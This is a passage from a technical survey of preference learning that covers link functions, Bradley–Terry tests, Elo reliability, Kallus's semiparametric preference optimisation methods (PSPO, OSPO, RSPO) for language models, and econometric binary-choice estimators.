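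Heckel and colleagues then proved a lower bound for algorithms that know the link. Suppose all win rates lie between m and 1 − m, and an algorithm is right with probability at least 1 − δ on every such table that fits the link. On average it needs at least

c · ln(1/(2δ)) · (the same sum of 1/gap²), with c = (m/2.004) · (smallest slope of σ / largest slope of σ)²,

where the slopes are those over the allowed range of win rates. For the logistic link, c is 0.164 if win rates stay between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 if they stay between 25% and 75%. The two bounds have the same form, so knowing the link can save at most a logarithmic factor. Tables that fit a link are not easier on the whole either. For any scores that some table in this range produces, a table that fits the link produces the same scores.

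The result weakens as win rates approach 0 and 1. At m = 1%, the constant c for the logistic link is about 0.000008, so the assumption could save a lot of data. In the extreme case where the better item always wins, sorting finds the best of n items in about n·log n comparisons. The algorithm of Heckel and colleagues needs about n²·log n, because the top two items have the same results against every other item, and the algorithm picks opponents at random, so it rarely compares the two directly.

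In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues compared their algorithm with two others that have guarantees under the Bradley–Terry model. On data from that model, theirs needed fewer comparisons unless the largest win rate was close to 1. They then replaced a growing share of the win rates with random numbers. Their algorithm stayed accurate, while the other two needed far more comparisons and often named the wrong item, even when the win rates departed only slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. Heckel and colleagues acknowledge that the other two were not designed for such data.

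### Estimating win rates without a link

Some decisions require the win rates themselves. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) estimated the whole table of win rates for n items from one comparison of each pair. They assumed only strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if one item ranks above another, it beats every third item at least as often as the other does. The best possible estimator then has an average squared error of order 1/n, up to a factor of (ln n)². With a known link such as the logistic or the probit, the error is also of order 1/n.

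The similarity is surprising, because strong stochastic transitivity allows tables that no link comes close to fitting. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with four cars, whose fuel economies are 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and whose comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always choose a car that is more economical by at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise they judge by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4 (75% of comparisons against 62.5%). Debreu's second condition, which holds under every increasing link, therefore requires car 1 to beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 in only 87.5% of comparisons, because buyers judge that pair by comfort, while car 2 beats car 4 every time because of its fuel economy.

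Real choices can behave this way. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) whose data "soundly rejected" every link function they tried but usually did not reject strong stochastic transitivity. Weaker forms of transitivity barely help with estimation. Assuming only that the higher-ranked item wins at least half the time leaves the worst-case error nearly as large as making no assumption.

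Dropping the link does make the computation harder. A standard optimisation finds the estimate quickly when the link is known, but without a known link the best estimator has to search over all n! possible orders, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can compute it. The fast method they analysed, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the table, has an error of order 1/√n. *Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* (2018) presents a faster-converging method based on sorting, and *Statistical and computational challenges in ranking* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2025) reports further progress but no complete solution.

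| Assumption and method | Average squared error | For n = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Known link, fast method | n^(−1) | 0.0001 |
| Transitivity, best possible method | n^(−1) | 0.0001 |
| Transitivity, fast method of 2015 | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 |
| Transitivity, fast method of 2018 | n^(−3/4) | 0.001 |
| Transitivity, best fast method in the 2025 survey | n^(−5/6) | 0.0005 |

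*Optimal rates for ranking a permuted isotonic matrix in polynomial time* (2023) closes the gap for a looser model of experts answering questions, in which a better expert does at least as well on every question but the questions need not have an order of difficulty. It gives a fast method that is as accurate as any method can be, up to logarithmic factors. However, the best possible error is larger in this model, of order n^(−2/3) for n experts and n questions with about one observation per expert and question.

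None of these results shows that a system can learn rewards equally well without a link. Ranking items and estimating win rates are both easier than recovering the differences in reward between items. Even an exact win rate implies a different reward gap under each link. The results also rely on items that appear in many comparisons. A language model's response often appears in only one comparison, so counting its wins is of little use.

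### Predicting the third pair

Suppose τ2 beats τ1 in 70% of comparisons, and τ1 beats τ0 in 80%. Strong stochastic transitivity implies only that τ2 beats τ0 at least 80% of the time. A link gives an exact figure, so comparisons of τ2 with τ0 can test the link.

| Link | Sum of the two reward differences | Predicted win rate of τ2 over τ0 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 + 1.386 = 2.234 | 90.3% |
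| Probit | 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.366 | 91.4% |
| Clipped linear | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 100% |

A single win for τ0 over τ2 is enough to refute the linear link. To have an 80% chance of telling the logistic link from the probit, a test at the 5% level needs about 5,700 comparisons of the third pair, even if the first two win rates are known exactly. If all three rates have to be estimated, it needs about 11,500 comparisons of each pair.

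Such a test can reject a link only if the compared pairs form a loop, as with the Bradley–Terry condition of Pukdee and colleagues. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves the corresponding result for margins of victory, which should add up in the same way as reward differences. Without a loop, the paper's test statistic is exactly zero, however badly the model fits the pairs that were not compared. The paper also reports persistent inconsistencies in NBA basketball results, which contain many loops.

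### A test for a given link

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, combine all the loops in a dataset into one test. The analyst chooses a link σ, and the test asks whether any assignment of rewards to the n items reproduces the true win rates. Write p for the true win rate of a pair and q for the rate that σ predicts. The separation distance is

(1/n) · √(sum of (p − q)² over all pairs), for the rewards that make it smallest.

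When people have compared every pair, this distance is roughly the typical gap between the true win rates and the closest rates the link allows. Finding the rewards that minimise the distance is awkward, so Makur and Singh use the maximum-likelihood rewards instead and prove that this substitution changes the distance by at most a constant factor.

To estimate the distance, they split the data in half and fit the rewards to one half, which gives a prediction q for each pair. If a pair has m comparisons in the other half and its first item won Z of them, the pair contributes

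Z(Z − 1)/(m(m − 1)) − 2qZ/m + q²

to the test statistic. The first term is the share of pairs of answers in which both answers favour the first item, and its average is p². The whole expression therefore averages p² − 2pq + q², or (p − q)². Simply squaring the observed gap, Z/m − q, would mistake sampling noise for misfit. With ten comparisons and p = q = 0.7, that square averages 0.021, the same as a real gap of 14 percentage points. The test rejects the link if the sum over all pairs exceeds a threshold.

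If people compare every pair of n items k times, the smallest separation that a test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk), and Makur and Singh prove that no test can improve on this order. For 100 items and ten comparisons per pair, 1/√(nk) is 3.2 percentage points, although each observed win rate has a standard error of up to 16 points. Pooling thousands of pairs reveals a misfit too small to detect in any one of them. The theory requires win rates bounded away from 0 and 1 and a sufficiently smooth link, such as the logistic or the probit.

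Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, had already found the same threshold for the logistic link alone. They also showed that a separation of order 1/√n can make the Bradley–Terry ranking differ from the ranking by average win rate. That separation is larger than the detection threshold by a factor of √k, so with enough comparisons per pair, a test can detect misfits just large enough to change rankings.

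In practice, Makur and Singh set the threshold by simulation. They generated 400 datasets from preference models that satisfy the link and took the value that 5% of the statistics exceeded. They then applied the test to the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where people compare the answers of two language models, and recomputed the statistic for many random splits of the data. The statistic exceeded the threshold in about 10% of the splits for small groups of language models, and in about 60% for the 21 language models with the most data. Both the logistic and probit links fitted small groups well and large groups badly.

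A rejection may have a cause other than the shape of the link. Makur and Singh recorded which answer appeared first, but their model predicts the same win rate in either order, so a habit of favouring the first answer would also count as misfit. They tested NBA results in the same way, separating home from away games. The models fitted a few recent seasons but failed over longer periods, which they attribute to changes in team strength.

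### Why simple ratings predict well anyway

The Elo system, which rates chess players and language models, is usually understood as fitting the Bradley–Terry model one game at a time. The predicted probability that player 1 beats player 0 is q = σ(r1 − r0), where σ is the logistic link. After the game, player 1's rating rises by η(o − q), where o is 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and η sets the size of the update. Player 0's rating falls by the same amount.

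Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested whether real games follow the Bradley–Terry model with fixed ratings. Their eight datasets cover chess, Go, Renju, Scrabble, tennis, StarCraft, Hearthstone decks, and language models. They split each dataset at random and estimated ratings from one half. On the other half they fitted the model twice, with and without those ratings as two extra inputs. For Hearthstone and the language models, they used a different pair of extra inputs. If the model holds, the extra inputs should improve the fit only by chance. The test rejected the model on all eight datasets, with p-values of 0.001 or less.

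These p-values are weaker evidence about the link than they seem. The fitted ratings can already account for the difference between the two extra inputs, so only their sum adds information. Tang and colleagues also swapped the two players at random in half of the games, so the sum cannot systematically predict the winner, whatever the true win rates are. This may explain why the test with the original inputs did not reject the model even on Blotto, a game in which strategies beat one another in cycles. With the inputs used for Hearthstone and the language models, the test can detect such cycles, so those two rejections are more informative.

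A further test used each player's current Elo rating, computed only from earlier games. It rejected the model on all eight datasets at the faster of two update speeds and on six at the slower. Current ratings can add information when players' strength changes over time, so these rejections are stronger evidence against fixed ratings than against the logistic curve. Matchmaking was also not random, with a correlation of 0.40 between opponents' ratings in online chess.

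Even so, Elo often predicted the next game better than two methods that are more flexible. One gives each player several ratings and can represent cycles, and the other tracks the win rate of each pair. The table gives the average logistic loss, where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693.

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Several ratings per player | Win rate of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
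| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Language models | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing the loss into two parts: the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight, which includes error from a wrong model, and regret, the extra loss incurred while learning. A flexible method reduces the first part but has more to learn, which adds regret. The tennis data contain 190,230 games among 7,245 players, who form about 26 million pairs, so most pairs never meet and their win rates stay unknown. The Hearthstone data contain only 27 decks, with thousands of games for each, and the flexible methods perform better there.

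Each Elo update is a step of gradient descent on the logistic loss, which is convex. For N players and T games, the average regret is therefore at most of order √(N/T), however the results are generated. This guarantee is too weak to explain the tennis figures by itself. With Tang and colleagues' constants, the bound is about 4.1 per game, while giving each player a 50% chance has a loss of only 0.693. Their simulations support the explanation better. With 100,000 games that were transitive but did not follow the Bradley–Terry model, Elo did well among 1,000 players, but more flexible methods could overtake it among 100.

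Letting only the link vary is a much smaller change than estimating every pair separately. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, learned an increasing link together with the ratings, and this predicted football, baseball and tennis results better than fixed links did.

### What a passed test leaves open

The small groups of language models that passed Makur and Singh's test are only weak evidence for either link. Five items form ten pairs, and the model has four free parameters, which leaves six independent checks, compared with 190 for 21 items. With the same number of comparisons per pair, the smallest detectable misfit is also about twice as large for five items as for 21.

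If the items are close in quality, even unlimited data on a few of them can barely distinguish the links. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time. The logistic and probit links both predict that A beats C 59.9% of the time, and the linear link predicts 60%, because all three curves are nearly straight around zero. A link that passes a test on such items may still be wrong for large differences in reward, where the curves separate. The three-outcome example of Wang and colleagues also showed that two links can fit the same win rates exactly and still lead to different choices of action.

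A test also covers only the pairs that people compared. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, in which player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never meet. The games that do take place are these:

- Player 1 beats player 2 in 99% of games.
- Player 2 beats player 4 in 70%.
- Player 4 beats player 5 in 51%.
- Player 3 beats player 5 in 99%.

The Bradley–Terry model fits all four win rates perfectly, with ratings of 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0 for players 1 to 5, and predicts that player 3 would beat player 2 in 98% of games. In truth, player 2 would also beat player 5 in 99% of games, but the two never meet, so player 2's rating depends on the closer results against player 4. The true win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, so the players have a clear order, but the ratings put them in the wrong one. No test on these games could reveal the error, because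 the four pairs form no loop.

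## Estimating the link and the policy together

An analyst who rejects the logistic link can try another formula, or assume none and estimate the link and the policy from the same answers. Kallus's identification theorem gives conditions under which unlimited comparisons determine the best policy without a formula for the link, but it does not show how to find that policy from limited data. Economists have worked on this estimation problem since the 1970s, and Kallus adapted three of their methods to language models.

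### Binary choice in economics

A comparison has the same form as the choices between two options that economists model, such as whether a commuter drives or takes the bus. Let Δ = φ(τ1) − φ(τ0) be the difference between the features of two trajectories. With a linear reward, a person picks τ1 if θ·Δ exceeds a random noise term, and the distribution function of this noise is the link σ. When σ is unknown, comparisons can determine the direction of θ (the ratios between its weights) but not its length.

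Charles Manski's maximum score estimator of 1975 picks the weights θ for which the sign of θ·Δ matches the most answers. Manski and Thompson (1985) point out in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation* that it works under very weak assumptions about the noise. The noise must have a median of zero for every pair, so that the better trajectory is preferred more than half the time, but its shape and spread may differ between pairs. However, the estimator's error shrinks slowly, as n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons.

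Estimates can converge faster if the noise has the same distribution for all pairs. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, maximised the likelihood jointly over the weights and all distribution functions. He proved that both estimates converge to the truth but did not establish how fast.

Aaron Han's 1987 maximum rank correlation estimator avoids estimating the link. It compares pairs of observations with different answers and selects the weights θ for which the "yes" observation most often has the larger θ·Δ. Sherman (1993) proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that its error shrinks as n^(−1/2), the usual rate when the link is known. However, it is not the most precise estimator for yes-or-no choices.

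Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, estimate the link by regression for each candidate θ and insert it into the likelihood. The error again shrinks as n^(−1/2), and its variance attains the lower bound that Cosslett (1987) derived in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators* for methods that do not know the noise distribution. In simulations, the estimator was only modestly less precise than maximum likelihood with the correct link. However, it has a poor reputation among practitioners, and *Indirect Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (2014) describes it as difficult to implement.

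Linearity is not essential either. *Nonparametric and Distribution-Free Estimation of the Binary Threshold Crossing and the Binary Choice Models* (Matzkin, 1992) showed that data can identify both the reward function and the noise distribution without a parametric form for either. *A Nonparametric Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* extends Han's criterion to functions that are increasing and concave and that double when all their inputs double. Such restrictions are common in economics, but there is no reason to expect a neural network's policy to satisfy them.

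### How the best policy reveals the reward

In Semiparametric Preference Optimization (SPO), Kallus sets a limit κ on the policy's average KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy within this limit, π*, has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, but κ determines β, because only one value, β*, makes the divergence exactly κ.

The reward is then β* ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a constant for each prompt, so the best policy determines the reward up to a common scale and these constants. In the earlier example, three responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1. With β = 0.5, the best policy makes the first response e times as likely as the second, and the second e² times as likely as the third. The logarithms of these factors are 1 and 2, which have the same ratio as the reward gaps, 0.5 and 1.

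Any candidate policy π therefore implies an index for each comparison of y1 with y0:

t = ln(π(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − ln(π(y0|x)/π_ref(y0|x)).

For the best policy, the difference in reward is β*t, so people prefer y1 with probability σ(β*t). Both σ and β* are unknown, but together they form a single increasing curve in t, which a learner can estimate without separating them. This is a single-index model, because the prompt and the two responses affect the preference probability only through t. DPO uses the same index but fixes the curve as logistic.

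This reduction works only if the limit on divergence binds. If a policy that always gives the best response stayed within the limit, we could learn nothing from it about the sizes of the reward gaps. The reduction also works for other divergences in the same family as KL divergence, which replace the logarithm with another fixed increasing function.

Because the index is determined only up to scale, the trained policy may be too close to the reference policy or too far from it. A last step corrects this by choosing β so that the policy proportional to π_ref^(1 − 1/β) · π^(1/β) has an average divergence of κ over a set of prompts. This step needs no further answers from people, and with m prompts it adds an error of order √(ln m/m). A language model can't compute this policy's probabilities for whole responses, so Kallus mixes the reference and trained models' scores for each next token. This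 approximation works best when the trained policy stays near the reference.

### PSPO: refitting an increasing curve

Profiled SPO (PSPO) follows Cosslett and gives each policy the increasing curve that suits it best. In practice it alternates between the curve and the policy:

1. Compute the index t of every comparison under the current policy, and sort the comparisons by t.
2. Find the increasing curve that makes the recorded answers most likely.
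3. Hold this curve fixed and improve the policy by gradient steps, as in DPO but with the fitted curve in place of the logistic.
4. Return to step 1.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves step 2 exactly. Suppose five comparisons have indices of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their answers are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means y1 won. The algorithm starts by predicting each answer exactly. These predictions fall from the second comparison to the third, which an increasing curve can't do, so the algorithm pools those two comparisons and predicts their average answer, 1/2, for both. The predictions are now 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, which never fall, so the algorithm stops. If pooling had created a new fall, it would have pooled again.

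Under this curve, the five answers have a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the highest that any increasing curve gives them. The logistic link with the same indices gives 0.076. If the policy changes so that the third comparison's index drops below the second's, the sorted answers become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the best curve gives them a probability of 1.

The example also shows why PSPO is hard to optimise. The best achievable likelihood depends only on the order of the indices, so it stays constant until two of them change places and then jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Step 3 avoids part of this problem by holding the curve fixed and drawing straight lines between its steps, but the curve is still flat wherever the algorithm has pooled comparisons. The curve also predicts some answers with certainty, and the loss would become infinite if an updated policy moved a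 comparison with the opposite answer into that range. Kallus keeps the predicted probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, and for language models also smooths the curve and mixes in 5% of the logistic link.

Yamasaki independently developed nearly the same procedure for rating players. It starts from logistic ratings, fits the curve by pooling, and then updates the ratings with steps chosen so that the training error never rises. The fit also includes the mirror image of each comparison, which guarantees that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

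In simulations with 25 to 400 players and a non-logistic link, refitting the curve once while keeping the logistic ratings fixed usually gave the best predictions, and many rounds of alternation led to overfitting. Some of the improvement came from making predictions less extreme, rather than from a better link, because the logistic model overfitted badly when data were scarce. In football and baseball, the method improved predictions only when it trained on a small share of the pairs. In tennis, with 457 players, it helped over a wider range of training shares, which may reflect a real departure from the logistic link.

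### OSPO: regressing the answers on the index

Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady. It estimates how often y1 wins among comparisons with a similar index, instead of using the increasing curve with the highest likelihood. For each comparison, it averages the answers to the other comparisons, giving more weight to those with a closer index. It then inserts this average into the likelihood and adjusts the policy.

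In the five-comparison example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives weights of 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The estimated win rates for the second, third and fourth comparisons are then 0.11, 0.91 and 0.55. Five answers are far too few for such a regression, but the example illustrates how it differs from pooling. The second comparison's own answer, a win, does not raise its estimate, which is low because y1 lost in both neighbouring comparisons. The estimated curve can also fall, as it does here from the third comparison to the fourth, and for a policy other than the best one it may fall even with unlimited data.

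The regression makes the method less sensitive to errors in the link. Near the best policy, small errors in the curve barely change which policy has the highest likelihood. The size of the remaining effect depends on how smooth the curves are. If they have two derivatives, a regression on n answers adds an error of about n^(−3/5), which shrinks faster than the n^(−1/2) error expected even in simple problems. If they only have a bounded slope, the added error is about n^(−1/3) and can dominate the total error.

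OSPO's likelihood doesn't determine the sign of a policy's index. If all indices change sign, the regression curve is reflected and the predictions stay the same, so a policy that favours the worst responses can have the same likelihood as one that favours the best. After training, OSPO therefore checks whether larger indices go with more wins for y1 and reverses the sign of the index if they don't.

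### RSPO: ranking comparisons against each other

Ranking SPO (RSPO) follows Han and does not estimate the link. If all pairs share one increasing link, a larger index means a higher chance that y1 wins, so a comparison that y1 won should tend to have a larger index than one that y1 lost. RSPO picks the policy for which this ordering holds most often.

The criterion is easier to understand when the link is symmetric, because the order of the two responses is then arbitrary. Let a_i be the index of the preferred response over the other in comparison i. It is positive if the policy agrees with the person and negative if it doesn't. Reversing a second comparison j, so that its loser comes first, changes its index from a_j to −a_j. The two comparisons are then in the right order if a_i > −a_j, or a_i + a_j > 0.

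Suppose the policy agrees with one answer by a margin of 2 and disagrees with another by a margin of 1. The sum is positive, so RSPO counts the two comparisons as correctly ordered. If the margins were 1 and 2, it would not. A policy therefore scores well if its disagreements with people fall mostly where its margins are small, which is where noise should produce most of the surprising answers. RSPO thus uses the sizes of reward differences as well as their signs. Kallus proves that, with unlimited data, an index maximises the criterion exactly when some increasing function maps that index to the true one. The identification condition then implies that the two indices differ only in scale.

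Counting correctly ordered pairs gives no useful gradient. The version that Kallus runs replaces the count with a logistic loss, which turns RSPO into a pairs-of-pairs variant of DPO:

- DPO minimises Σ ln(1 + exp(−a_i)) over all comparisons i.
- Pairs-of-pairs DPO minimises Σ ln(1 + exp(−(a_i + a_j))) over all pairs of comparisons i and j.

A batch of 4 comparisons gives 16 terms, so each sampled answer is used several times.

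The replacement brings back the assumption that RSPO was meant to avoid. Suppose y1 won exactly one of two comparisons, with indices t1 and t0. Under the logistic link, the odds that it won the first rather than the second are exp(t1 − t0), and the pairs-of-pairs loss is the log loss for this prediction. Under another link, the prediction is wrong. Both losses then move the index towards the log-odds of each win rate, though they weight errors differently.

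Known results on such substitutes give only limited reassurance, because they compare the logistic loss with its minimum over all possible functions. If the loss is within ε of that minimum, the ranking criterion is within order √ε of its maximum, and the index error is of order ε^(1/4). With a non-logistic link, however, the log-odds of the win rates generally don't add up the way differences between indices must, so no policy reaches the minimum and ε need not shrink to zero as the data grow.

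### What the theorems guarantee

Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the best policy when run to its true optimum, but the theorem gives no convergence rate. It assumes realizability, the identification condition, a policy class that is not too complex, and data that cover the reference policy's responses. Sampling both responses from the reference policy ensures this coverage.

Two of the conditions have a minor conflict. Independent draws from a finite set of responses are sometimes identical, and the coverage condition requires the data to include these identical pairs. Their index is always zero, so zero has positive probability, but the theorem does not allow this for any single index value. Excluding identical pairs should fix the problem, since they carry no information about the reward.

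OSPO and RSPO have convergence rates, but under stronger assumptions. One is that if some curve applied to a candidate's index nearly reproduces the true index, a straight line nearly does so too. Another is that the slope of the true link stays above zero over the whole range of the index. The flat stretches that cause trouble for methods with a known link therefore remain a problem when the link is unknown.

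The rates depend on how rich the policy class is. When a finite number of parameters describes it, both errors typically shrink as √(ln n/n). Kallus describes richer classes with an exponent p, where approximating every member to accuracy ε takes about exp(ε^(−p)) representatives. For smooth functions, p is the number of variables divided by the number of derivatives, so four variables and two derivatives give p = 2. If p = 2 and the indices have bounded densities, the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO.

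This comparison may be unfair to RSPO. Its theorem is stated in terms of the complexity of the rankings that the indices produce. The n^(−1/12) rate comes from converting one measure of complexity into the other, and that conversion may be quite loose. A class whose rankings are simpler than the conversion implies would have a faster rate.

These rates apply to the index. Another theorem bounds the error in the policy's probabilities by a constant times the error in the index, but it assumes a minimum probability for every response the reference policy can produce. A language model that can write any text of 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has more than 10^600 possible responses, so the minimum would be below 10^(−600). The theorem doesn't give the constant's dependence on this minimum, so the bound may have no practical value for such a model.

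Realizability is also a strong assumption. Without it, each learner finds whatever best fits the answers by its own criterion, and the class may contain a better policy. Kallus expects nearly the right result if the policy class comes close to containing the best policy, but proving this would require further assumptions about how strongly each criterion penalises a bad policy.

### Two experiments with simulated answers

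Both experiments take a known reward and simulate the answers, so that only the link changes. The link is an even mixture of two logistic curves, shifted by s in opposite directions:

σ(x) = ½ · L(4(x − s)) + ½ · L(4(x + s)), where L is the logistic function.

Such a link could arise if half of the people gave a bonus of s points to the response in one position and the other half gave it to the response in the other. The table shows the win rates this link implies.

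| Lead in reward | s = 0 (logistic) | s = 0.75 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 63.1% | 50.9% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 86.5% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 97.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 94.0% |

At s = 1.5, people can barely tell apart responses that differ by less than one point. Converting the win rates with the logistic formula would make a lead of 2 look more than 11 times as large as a lead of 1.

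In the smaller experiment, each situation consists of 20 random numbers and the policy chooses among 10 actions. A randomly initialised network with two hidden layers defines the true reward, and the trained policies have the same architecture, so realizability holds by construction. Kallus used each method to train a policy on 1,000 comparisons, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the average rewards at a KL divergence of 0.2.

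With the logistic link, all methods did well. As s grew, DPO and the pairs-of-pairs form of RSPO both lost reward, though RSPO handled small distortions better. PSPO got less reward than the best methods, which fits its uneven loss, but its reward stayed roughly constant as the link changed. OSPO did best at every value of s. Its small decline at large s could occur even without a wrong formula, because the slope of the link at zero falls from 1 at s = 0 to about 0.01 at s = 1.5, so comparisons of similar responses carry little information for any method.

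The other experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each of 5,000 prompts, the model wrote two responses of up to 128 tokens. A larger model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored the responses in place of people. Kallus rescaled the score differences to a standard deviation of 1 and drew the answers from the same kind of link, without the factor of 4.

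The methods performed similarly under the logistic link. As the distortion grew, DPO's performance fell more than that of the three SPO methods, but PSPO and OSPO were unstable. The pairs-of-pairs loss was the most stable of the three, probably because it is nearly as easy to optimise as DPO. In the smaller experiment, by contrast, OSPO was clearly best.

Kallus advises reading these results qualitatively, which is sensible because the experiment was small. Each setting had four runs, and evaluation used 64 prompts, all from the set used to build the training data. A run consisted of 100 batches of 4 comparisons, so it used only about 400 of the 5,000 answers for updating the policy. PSPO refitted its curve every 50 steps, so a run had time for only about two fits. The instability may therefore be due more to short training than to the methods.

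Neither experiment tests whether real people share one link. The simulated answers share one by construction, and all three learners rely on that assumption. A fitted link would account for any increasing distortion common to all pairs, but not for annotators who are more careful on some prompts than on others.

### When the noise varies from pair to pair

Suppose we keep only Manski's assumption that the noise has a median of zero for each pair. A win rate of 70% can then mean a small lead with little noise or a large lead with a lot of noise, and the amount of noise can differ from pair to pair. The earlier sets of rewards (0.5, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −0.5) rank three responses in the same order but lead to different policies under a KL penalty. For any win rates where the better response of each pair wins more than half the time, we can choose a noise distribution for each pair that makes either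 set of rewards fit exactly. The same is true of any index with the right sign on every pair, so we can learn only the signs from the answers.

Linear rewards are an exception, because the weights can be determined from where the sign changes. Suppose the reward is the first feature plus w times the second. If response A leads by 1 on the second feature, the majority switches to response B once B leads by more than w on the first. When the features vary continuously, finding this point determines w. But if each feature can differ only by −1, 0 or 1, every w above 1 produces the same majorities. In *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2023) find that in such cases maximum score converges to a larger region around the set of weights that fit, rather than to the set itself.

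This exception does not apply to a flexible policy class. Kallus points out that such a class can raise or lower the reward differences in one region without changing any sign, so even knowing every sign does not determine the best policy.

Even for linear rewards, an estimator that uses only signs converges slowly. Suppose the estimated boundary between wins and losses is off by a small distance δ. Only about nδ of the n comparisons lie between the true and the estimated boundary, and their win rates differ from 1/2 by an amount of order δ. The error therefore changes the expected number of matching answers by about nδ², while random variation changes the actual number by about √(nδ). These are equal when δ is about n^(−1/3), so smaller errors are hard to distinguish from noise. RSPO avoids this by comparing each index with many others instead of only with zero. Averaging over these thresholds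 smooths out the jumps in the objective, but the method works only if all pairs share one link.

The jumps also make it hard to judge how uncertain the estimate is. A common approach is the bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on resampled data, but *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) warns that the classical version can behave erratically here. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, replaced the jump with a smooth curve that becomes steeper as the data grow. If the noise distribution has k derivatives, the error shrinks as n^(−k/(2k + 1)), or n^(−2/5) for k = 2. This rate is always slower than n^(−1/2), and no method can improve on it without further assumptions.

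Replacing the jump with the logistic loss instead turns maximum score into DPO. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this recovers the direction of a linear reward, with an error of order n^(−1/2), even if the link isn't logistic. Win rates must depend on a single index, and among comparisons with the same true index, the average index under any other weights must be proportional to the true one. Normally distributed feature differences with mean zero satisfy the second condition.

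The proof replaces each candidate's index with that average. Because the logistic loss is convex, averaging cannot raise the expected loss, so some multiple of the true index is always at least as good as the candidate. The three-response example with the linear link lacked this symmetry, and the logistic loss distorted the ratio of the rewards there. There is no obvious reason to expect the symmetry in the features inside a language model.

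Kallus still sees a use for Horowitz's smoothed objective in language models, where it would train the policy to favour whichever response most people prefer. The resulting policy would be optimal for some reward that orders the responses correctly, but not necessarily for the true reward.

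## Improving a policy from the direction of preference alone

Kallus's methods learn from a fixed set of answers, so they have to recover the relative sizes of all reward differences from it. A learner that can try out new policies can instead change its current policy slightly at random, ask people which version did better, and move towards the winner. This method needs no reward model. If the learner uses only the winner of each comparison, it doesn't need a formula for the link either.

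### Searching with comparisons

Suppose a list of d numbers, θ, determines the policy, and write V(θ) for the policy's value. The gradient g of V points in the direction where V rises fastest. Adding a small vector μv to θ changes the value by about μ(g·v), which is positive if v points uphill. Without rewards, the learner can't compute g, but it can ask for a comparison between the policies given by θ and θ + μv.

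*Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) used this idea to tune search engines, inferring the comparisons from users' behaviour. Its method, dueling bandit gradient descent, compares the current settings with a randomly perturbed version and moves towards that version if it wins. The perturbed version wins with probability about 1/2 + σ′(0)μ(g·v), where σ′(0) is the slope of the link at zero. Over many random directions, the moves due to the constant 1/2 cancel out, and the rest point uphill on average.

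This argument requires a smooth link. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022) point out in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* that Yue and Joachims also set an easier goal, because they measured success in win probabilities, which the learner observes, instead of in the hidden values.

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, showed how strongly the link's shape near zero affects how fast the error shrinks with more comparisons. Their motivating examples included fitting glasses or a hearing aid, where the patient answers "better or worse?". They assumed that when two settings differ in value by x, the better one wins with probability at least 1/2 + c|x|^k, up to some cap. The exponent k describes how flat the link is at zero. The table shows how the error shrinks with the number of comparisons T if the value has a single peak and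 curves downwards in every direction at no less than a fixed rate.

| k | Link near zero | Error after T comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jumps at zero, so the better setting has a clear majority however small its lead | Shrinks faster than any power of T |
| 1/2 | Infinitely steep at zero | T^(−1) |
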